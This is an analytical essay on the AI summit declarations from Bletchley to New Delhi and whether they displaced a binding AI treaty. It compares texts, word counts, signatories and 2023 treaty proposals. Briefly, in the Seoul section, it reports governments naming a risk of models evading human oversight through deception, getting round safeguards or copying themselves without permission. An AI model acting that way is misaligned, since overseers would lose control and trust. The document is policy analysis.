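# The AI Summit Declarations since Bletchley and the Question of a Binding AI Treaty

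## The complaint about the AI summits

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a declaration, which is a political statement that governments agree on and that creates no legal duty. None has led to a global treaty on AI. A treaty, also called a convention, is a written agreement between states, or with international organisations, that binds those that join it under international law. Critics think the declarations and the lack of a treaty are connected.

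The critics' strongest complaint is that the summits wasted a rare chance to negotiate a binding treaty. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could do harm across borders that no government can prevent alone. In 2023 heads of government cared about this, which is rare and never lasts long, and they responded with a meeting. The meeting gave each of them something to announce. The UK government (2023) announced a "world-first agreement" on the opening day, though the agreement obliged nobody to do anything. A leader who had just joined it had little reason to ask for treaty talks a month later. The governments at Bletchley also agreed to hold more summits, so anyone who wanted something firmer could always be told to wait a year. Meanwhile the hosts turned from safety to investment and access, and the US government became less interested in international rules.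 On this account the summits were worse than nothing, because without them governments would have had to respond to the pressure of 2023 in some other way.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months cabinets as well as engineers were discussing AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May and began warning publicly about AI. Later that month he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Rishi Sunak,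 then the British prime minister, announced his summit in June, and the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened at Bletchley.

Most critics voice only part of the complaint, but *Do AI summits work?* (2026), an expert comment published by the London policy institute Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, comes fairly close to the whole. It dismissed the governance efforts so far as limited, non-binding and too small for the pace of the technology. It also complained that safety and security, which once defined the agenda, now compete with promises to speed AI up and spread it. "A global treaty on AI is a distant dream," it concluded. Chatham House saw the United States and China as the obstacle, rather than the summits, because it thought any global deal was impossible without their agreement.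 It credited each summit with some progress and preferred an imperfect summit to none. It recommended smaller expert and regional meetings whose results governments could take to the big summits later.

Other criticism focused on the Paris summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed by Paris. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris text, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Even if these criticisms are right, a better summit might not have led to a treaty.

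### Three claims in one

The complaint contains three separate claims. The *displacement claim* is that the summits replaced treaty negotiations that would otherwise have begun. The *dilution claim* is that the summits after Bletchley focused less on safety than Bletchley did. The *feasibility claim* is that a binding agreement was achievable despite the positions of the United States and China.

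The claim that the summits displaced treaty talks is the hardest to test, because it concerns talks that never took place. The absence of a treaty proves little, since there would also be none if no government had wanted one. The order of events doesn't help much either, because a great deal besides the summits happened after 2023. Better evidence would be a government that was ready to propose negotiations but held back because a summit was coming, a draft mandate that officials shelved, or a minister who answered calls for a treaty by pointing to Bletchley. The claim would be weaker if no state backed the treaty proposals of 2023, or if the governments that attended the summits were negotiating binding rules elsewhere in the same months. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, was drafting a convention on AI at the time, so the summits did not stop every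 negotiation. That leaves the narrower question of whether they stopped one on frontier AI that included China. The summits may also have helped. Governments often agree on loose language first and on duties later, so if summit texts had found their way into binding talks, that would suggest the summits were a first step rather than a substitute.

Much of the evidence on dilution is public, since anyone can compare the declarations. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. But counting how often the word "safety" appears is a poor measure. A critic would need to find that governments dropped risks they had named at Bletchley, promised less about them, or promised the same but stopped checking whether the promises were kept. The claim would look weaker if the safety work had merely moved elsewhere,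 perhaps to the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, or to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary promises that AI companies made at Seoul in May 2024.

The wider guest list also complicates the comparison, because many of the governments that joined later want something other than safety from these meetings. Before the UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for poorer countries to develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. A declaration that gives more room to access may therefore reflect what its new endorsers asked for, rather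 than hosts losing their nerve.

Whether a binding treaty is feasible depends heavily on the date. In August 2026, Tanner and colleagues described China and the United States building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries had signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, while the United States had gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. This division makes a treaty difficult now, but it is weak evidence about the autumn of 2023, when the United States had a different president. Better evidence would be whether American or Chinese officials offered or accepted binding terms on AI at the time, whether either state joined a binding text on AI, and whether the two had struck comparable bargains when relations were worse. Refusals to sign are evidence against feasibility, because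 a government that rejects a non-binding statement seems unlikely to accept binding duties, though it may object to the wording rather than to the idea of an agreement.

Whether a binding AI treaty was possible depends as much on its content as on its timing, and people who disagree about this often have different treaties in mind. A framework convention sets general duties, creates a forum and leaves detailed rules to later agreements, so governments can join it without committing to much. A treaty that capped the training of large models would need a way for parties to verify each other's compliance, and that would let foreign inspectors near some of the most valuable laboratories in the world.

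The claim that the summits displaced treaty talks depends largely on whether an agreement was feasible in 2023. If it was not, the summits can at most have displaced talks that would have failed. The dilution claim does not depend on feasibility, because the later summits may have lost Bletchley's focus even if a treaty was never possible.

### How a state becomes bound

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for making treaties. Once negotiators have settled a text, states usually join in two steps. First, a state signs the treaty to endorse it. In most cases the state does not yet have to carry out the terms, but it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. The state then ratifies the treaty, normally after approval at home, and so agrees to be bound by it. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds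 of the senators present to ratify what US law counts as a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties.

Signing a treaty can have much less effect than headlines suggest. Even a state that has ratified a treaty may have to wait for it to enter into force, or start to apply. Negotiators set the condition for this, often a minimum number of ratifications, and they can set it too high. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States signed it that year, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and the treaty is still not in force.

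Once a treaty is in force, a party that breaks it violates international law. Other parties can demand that it stop, claim reparation, and in some cases suspend their own obligations in response. A party can usually leave, but it must follow the treaty's procedure and give notice, and its obligations continue until the notice period ends.

Unlike treaties, declarations are what lawyers call soft law, written commitments that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding. A government can drop one overnight without breaking any law, though it may annoy its partners and look unreliable.

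Whether a document is binding depends on its terms and the circumstances in which it was made, not on its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm", "welcome" and "resolve", and the text has no provision on ratification or entry into force. The EU's member states approved the Paris text on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) recorded this as the approval of an "NBI", the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

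States can break binding treaties and follow non-binding agreements. A treaty creates a legal duty, but in international law there is seldom anyone who can compel a state to comply. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected much of China's claim to the South China Sea. The award was binding on China, but China declared it void and carried on. The capital standards set by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, have no legal force, yet the committee's members have largely written them into domestic law, which binds the banks. It is therefore fair to ask whether states have kept the summit declarations, and whether they would have kept an AI treaty.

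### The four summits

The table gives each summit's main text and its endorsers, according to the official lists or, for New Delhi, the host government's count.

| Summit | Date | Host | Main text | Endorsers | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023); New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
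| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (11 February 2025) | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and international organisations (21 February 2026); 91 by March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

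The Bletchley row follows the list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Seoul row understates attendance at the summit because the leaders' session was small by design. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the declaration, names the session's eleven participants. A day later, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). By that count, the group hardly shrank after Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the ministerial statement, and Mexico and New Zealand are new.

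The authoritative list of Paris signatories is the one the French presidency published on the closing day in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). It omits six of the 28 Bletchley countries: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other counts circulate, partly because a different version of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered signatories. That version mixes governments with bodies such as UNESCO, Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face, lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia.

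The number of endorsers of the New Delhi declaration rose from 88 to 91 after the summit. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the original 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to the ministry's statement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The government magazine New India Samachar also gave the total as 91 in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), published in its issue for the second half of March. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, named the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom among the endorsers, which makes New Delhi the first summit since Bletchley whose main text all three countries in the table supported.

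Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The UN's Global Dialogue, a separate process, met in Geneva in 2026 and reconvenes in New York in May 2027.

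## What the four summit declarations say

Critics who accuse the later summits of retreating from safety compare them with the Bletchley Declaration, so its wording is the baseline. Most of its roughly 1,135 words describe dangers and principles, with much less space given to promises.

### The Bletchley baseline

The Bletchley Declaration describes risks at two levels. For AI already in daily use, it lists fairness, bias, privacy, human oversight and deceptive content among the problems to address. For frontier AI, it describes potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either from deliberate misuse or from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that systems might do something other than what their makers wanted. The signatory governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also thought frontier systems could make disinformation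 worse.

The verbs show how much the signatories took on. In diplomatic drafting, to "affirm", "recognise" or "note" something is to record a view. "Resolve" is stronger because it introduces what governments intend to do themselves. The signatories used it four times, resolving to work together for safe AI, to step up cooperation on frontier risks "and as appropriate act", to support a network of research on frontier safety, and to keep up a global dialogue alongside that research. Nearly all of this is discussion or research. Governments used a softer verb for the companies building the models, which they "encourage" to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. No signatory undertook to test, license or limit a model. Each country was free to write its own policies, and the only date in the text is in a promise to meet again in 2024.

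The Bletchley Declaration says that developers have a strong responsibility for the safety of frontier AI, and it mentions testing as one way to meet it. Some accounts overstate this. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. Testing was the subject of a separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China was not one of the ten countries.

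The declaration was also less focused on safety than its reputation suggests. Governments recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and welcomed policies that help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Innovation and access were minor themes from the start, although critics later treated them as out of place.

### Seoul's three texts

Governments and companies issued three main texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and critics' judgments of the summit depend a good deal on which ones they have read.

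The *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which leaders agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, is the best evidence of early dilution. The leaders present safety, innovation and inclusivity together as "inter-related goals" and refer to a "broad range of risks" without naming any. They support creating AI safety institutes, say they will "strive" to promote cooperation on safety research, and only "note" the promises companies had made. An annex lists steps the participants may take together, such as sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. The eleven endorsers had also agreed to the testing statement at Bletchley.

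Ministers met the next day and went further than Bletchley. The ministerial statement of the AI Seoul Summit named two severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. These behaviours are more specific than Bletchley's "issues of control", and an engineer could try to test for them. Ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and in promoting credible outside evaluations of the dangerous ones. The Seoul list of severe risks leaves out cyberattacks, disinformation and the word "catastrophic", all of which appear in the Bletchley text.

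The most important passage concerns risk thresholds. A company's risk threshold is a stated level of danger above which it promises not to develop or release a model. Ministers wanted governments to identify the thresholds at which danger becomes severe. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society on this and on defining the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

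Under this wording, the ministers planned only to work together on proposals for consideration. No country agreed to adopt or enforce a threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made a bolder claim, that countries were agreeing "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, went further still. Even so, this was the first time governments in the series had given themselves a defined piece of work on frontier risk and a date for it.

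The companies' promises were more specific than anything governments signed at the four summits. The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, names 16 companies. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the French summit, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and to monitor how close its models came to those thresholds. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may revise its approach later as long as it explains why. Thresholds agreed between states would have given outsiders a standard for judging the companies' own. More companies had joined by 7 February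 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but joining does not show that a company has complied.

Accounts conflict on whether China signed the ministerial statement at Seoul. The leaders' declaration was never open to China because, as CSIS reported, the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting. China attended that meeting in person and joined the discussions on safety, according to the British announcement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) also lists China among the governments present. Yet China is missing from both governments' lists of the 27 countries that adopted the statement. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*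 reports that Chinese representatives signed it, but the official lists contradict that. Neither government recorded a formal offer to China or a refusal, and neither gave a reason for its absence. Zhipu.ai is the only Chinese company on the original list of company commitments.

Allen and Adamson thought there was "some merit" in the complaint that new topics had diluted what made the British summit unique. The complaint fits the leaders' declaration but not the ministerial statement, which has separate sections on innovation and inclusivity and still contains more on frontier risk than the Bletchley Declaration.

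### Paris and the missing thresholds

French officials signalled the move from "safety" to "action" in 2024, when they told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit. In practice, "action" meant investment and deployment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the president of the European Commission followed with a €200 billion fund. Unlike the earlier hosts, France made clear that it was open for business, according to Euronews (2025). In his closing speech, Macron called for less red tape but defended regulation as a condition of trustworthy AI, DW reported.

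The AI Action Summit (2025) statement has about 795 words and lists six priorities, starting with access to AI. Much of it describes projects. Founding members had launched a platform for public-interest AI, and governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and recognised a need for a network of observatories on jobs. The word "risk" occurs once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The statement does not mention misuse, biological weapons or loss of control. Governments reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, and looked forward to several later conferences elsewhere.

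The Seoul promise on thresholds disappears from the summit texts with the Paris statement. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready before Paris, less than nine months later, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds, no proposals and no mention of the plan. In it, governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", a phrase that describes the companies' promises better than the governments' own. Governments set themselves a task with a deadline and then did not report on it, which is the strongest evidence in the texts for the dilution claim because it does not depend on tone or emphasis.

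It is less clear who wanted the risks left out. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text mentions the UN and has a paragraph on energy, so if the report is right, the United States got only one of the three omissions it wanted. It refused to sign. A draft of 30 January 2025, before the summit opened, already barely mentioned AI risks, according to Transformer's *Leaked*, which reproduced it.

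Safety researchers reacted angrily. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI risk, said the failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, wrote that, given the science, leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the chance to do so, as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, complained that participants had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the new International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bletchley had set in motion, was discussed in a back room.

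Others were less disappointed by the Paris summit. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations even if the official results showed little progress. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three Oxford scholars, accept the dilution claim but see the change as an improvement. In *Expert Comment*, they called the Paris text a "welcome shift away" from the safety framing of the earlier meetings, though they also thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance.

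The United Kingdom, which had started the series, also declined to sign. A spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and a spokesman said "This isn't about the US" in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025). In July a minister, Baroness Twycross, repeated the two reasons almost word for word in answer to a question from the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

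Taken at face value, Britain refused to sign because the declaration had been watered down. Law Gazette contrasted Britain with the United States, whose vice-president had come to warn against too much precaution, and concluded that the two had apparently stayed out for opposite reasons. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, was disappointed by the text and glad that neither country had signed. But Britain's stated reasons are thin. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. His institute had itself called the declaration "not strong enough" and said that the agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits, in UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

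### New Delhi

A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had less on both of the points Britain had raised in Paris. Its only text on global governance is general support for cooperation, and it has no passage on national security. Governments sign weak statements for many diplomatic reasons, so this doesn't prove that the reasons Britain gave in Paris were false, but it suggests that Britain didn't refuse to sign there only because the text was weak.

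Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, correctly noted that the New Delhi declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". The official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026), about 890 words long, also omits "safe", "harm" and "frontier". However, Bologa slightly misquotes the passage on security. She has it saying that potential security aspects "remain important", but governments wrote that it remains important to deepen their understanding of those aspects, which concedes less.

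The words were already missing before the delegates arrived in New Delhi, so no last-minute bargain there explains their absence. EU officials circulated a revised draft to member states on 10 February 2026, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and it matches the final version almost word for word. All 27 member states endorsed the final version. Earlier drafts may have been different.

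The 2026 declaration lists no dangers under "Secure and Trusted AI". That section recognises the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. Elsewhere, the governments "take note" of something six times, usually a platform, charter or playbook. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. It does not occur in the Bletchley Declaration, which was no more binding, so the governments evidently wanted to make clear in 2026 that they were not making a commitment. The 2026 declaration sets no date for another meeting and does not mention the earlier summits.

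The New Delhi text drops much more than frontier risk. It omits human rights, consumer protection and market concentration, which governments had written about at Paris, and the bias and privacy problems from Bletchley. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis regretted the lack of concrete mechanisms against known harms such as bias, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs. He also found it striking that governments left out the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI, both of which they had backed at Paris. A critic unconcerned with extreme risks could therefore also call the New Delhi text diluted.

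### Counting the words

Word counts are a crude test, but anyone can repeat them. The counts exclude titles and lists of countries but include section headings. "Risks" and "risk-based" count as "risk", but "safe" and "safeguard" do not count as "safety". The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" 18 times in about 1,135 words, or 15.9 times per thousand words. The table gives the raw count for each text, with the rate per thousand words in brackets.

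| Text | Words (approx.) | "risk" | "safety" | "frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 8 (7.0) |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 680 | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.8) | 2 (2.9) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 1,770 | 22 (12.4) | 20 (11.3) | 13 (7.3) |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 795 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

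The break in wording comes between Seoul and Paris. How much the wording changed between Bletchley and Seoul depends on which Seoul text is used. In the leaders' declaration, "risk" is almost two-thirds less frequent than at Bletchley. In the ministerial statement, it is about a fifth less frequent, while "safety" and "frontier" are both slightly more frequent.

Word counts have other faults. They give a promise and a compliment the same weight. For example, two of the four uses of "safety" at Paris are in one sentence praising Bletchley and Seoul. The leaders' declaration has the highest rate for "safety" in the table but mentions no specific risk. The preferred terms also change. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the week of the Paris summit, so a search for "safety" would miss work under the new name. That does little to excuse the New Delhi text, which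 uses "secure" and "security" a total of four times without saying what the threat might be.

### What the extra signatures are worth

The hosts defend the wider themes on the grounds that they brought in more countries. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier explained how India and France had prepared for the Paris summit. Their working group of 29 states, with international organisations, companies and civil society groups, met for seven months and took a "broad lens" that ran from technical standards to safety frameworks. At the summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued more bluntly for breadth. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead. A declaration about the dangers of advanced models may be of little use to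 a government that cannot build or buy them.

The signatures support the hosts' claim. Three African states endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven the Paris statement and twelve the New Delhi one. The official New Delhi list has 92 names, 90 of them countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, China and the United States. Despite his criticisms, Komaitis thought the focus on health, farming and schools was a useful corrective to a debate dominated by existential risk. He added that the earlier summits had not set out to produce binding standards either.

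Wide participation could matter more than strong wording. A strong statement may achieve nothing if China or the United States ignores it, whereas a weak one that both sign keeps them in the habit of meeting. The Seoul threshold plan is a warning, because it was the most precise commitment governments made at any of the summits and it did not last until the next one.

But the newcomers cannot explain the whole change. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. Governments that had written of catastrophic harm in 2023 accepted a document without the word "risk" in 2026. A single text could also have covered both access and safety. The Seoul ministerial statement, which India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all agreed to, covers development and biological weapons in a few pages. Ninety countries might not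 have been able to agree on a text like that. Russia and Iran did not take part in Seoul, and China took part but did not sign.

The signatures also mean little unless the text commits countries to something specific. Bologa argued that the New Delhi declaration is broad by design, because it creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. An endorser that wants cheaper access to AI can quote its passages on affordability to richer countries, but a government worried about frontier models has nothing in it to quote to Washington or Beijing.

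Ó hÉigeartaigh deplored what happened in Paris but advised against trying to steer the New Delhi summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought that covering extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth in one meeting would confuse all three and weaken the results on each. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, starting with the British and American institutes and their allies. In his plan, a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, would act as a bridge to China.

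## Treaty proposals on the table in 2023

The displacement claim holds only if there was something for the summits to displace. Treaty talks at the UN usually begin with a negotiating mandate, a decision by states to set up a committee and tell it what kind of text to write. The General Assembly gave one for cybercrime in December 2019. Negotiators worked on that treaty throughout 2023, and the Assembly adopted it at the end of 2024. Nothing comparable existed for frontier AI when the Bletchley summit opened. There were a handful of proposals, most from scientists, companies and campaigners, and a few sympathetic remarks by people in power.

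### An atomic agency for AI

The best-known proposal was for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" one day. An international authority would inspect any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

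In its 2023 proposal for an international AI authority modelled on the IAEA, OpenAI did not say which states would set up the authority or what obligations they would have to it. The IAEA has a founding treaty, and most of its inspections depend on further agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires from its members. An AI authority with equivalent powers would have required governments to let foreign inspectors into private laboratories. OpenAI put that stage last, after companies had voluntarily adopted parts of the regime and individual countries had put them into practice. The promises that companies made at Seoul a year later fit the first step quite well.

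In June, UN Secretary-General Guterres told reporters that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it", according to a Reuters story in The New Arab, *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog*. The same story reported that Rishi Sunak had also supported the idea and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Sunak then hosted a summit that did not propose an agency, which is the best lead for the displacement claim in the public record. But there is no public sign that he ever asked another government to negotiate.

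The nuclear comparison had opponents from the start. A month after OpenAI's post, Watson argued in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, published by the Hudson Institute, that the IAEA was itself a failure. Guterres himself listed some difficulties in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023): powerful models were already widely available, AI tools could cross borders "leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

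A partial answer to the second point is that the chips that train frontier models are physical, expensive and hard to make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the nuclear and AI supply chains. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. An inspectorate could therefore track the chips. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, concedes that this argument weakens if developers learn to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

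Guterres then appointed an advisory body on AI, which he introduced at a press conference covered in the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*. The body could make recommendations but had no power to negotiate. Its final report in September 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and left a stronger institution for later, in case the risks became more serious. The agency idea therefore had a route through the UN that did not depend on the summits, but the UN's experts did not recommend an agency either.

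### The Security Council in July

Britain chaired the Security Council in July 2023 and held the Council's first meeting on AI. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that few governments used the public meeting to ask for a treaty.

Guterres said he welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity, without naming the states. None of the fifteen members took up the nuclear model in its speech, but two spoke of binding rules. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said it would be crucial to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI, but only "in the event that credible evidence emerges" of an existential risk. Ecuador's ambassador went further, saying that ethical principles were indispensable but not enough, and that his country would keep advocating a "legally binding international framework". Neither government offered a draft or suggested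 a committee to write one. These two states, the keenest on binding rules in July, were not among the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November.

Several other members wanted looser arrangements. Malta offered to work on a global agreement on common standards. Gabon wanted the UN to develop a regulatory framework with control mechanisms. Brazil thought the Council was the wrong place for the subject and preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. The American and Chinese ambassadors supported cooperation in general terms. Russia was the only member to reject an agency in principle. It said it opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and expected expert discussion of the risks to take years.

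Two outside experts spoke. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned against starting with "grand policy ideas" before anyone could measure what AI systems were capable of. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed a Council working group on AI, peace and security, but no member seconded the idea.

Remarks by the United Arab Emirates' minister support the critics' premise. He saw a "brief window of opportunity" in which the main players were willing to agree on guard-rails, and urged states to settle common rules before it was too late. He also warned against overregulation. The rest of the meeting suggests that the opportunity was more limited than he thought. Guterres asked for a binding instrument only to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control, with a deadline of 2026. For AI in general, he offered states options to debate.

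### Letters and drafts

Scientists and campaigners asked for more in the weeks before the summit. In October, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened a group of Chinese and Western researchers at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Their statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. The group wanted governments to register models above a capability threshold, order independent audits and define red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown. Nearly all of this was work for national regulators. Internationally, they asked for a "coordination process" on advanced AI, a global network of institutions for safety research and governance, and cooperation between governments on the ability to shut systems down, but not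 for a treaty.

The Financial Times, as quoted by the commentary site MR Online, reported that Yao's group wanted an international regulatory body. Those words are not in the group's published statement, so the report made the group sound bolder than its statement did.

The clearest demand for a treaty came on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists Bengio and Yi Zeng among the signatories of an open letter, along with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and a member of Anthropic's board. They wanted states to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and asked governments to set up a working group at Bletchley to draft a blueprint. Creating that group would have been something like giving a mandate to negotiate.

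The letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes that states cap the computing power used to train any AI model, and lower the cap over time because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. States would also set up a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. They would share access to models whose abilities stay within safe limits, so that each country has less reason to race to build its own. An international commission would check compliance.

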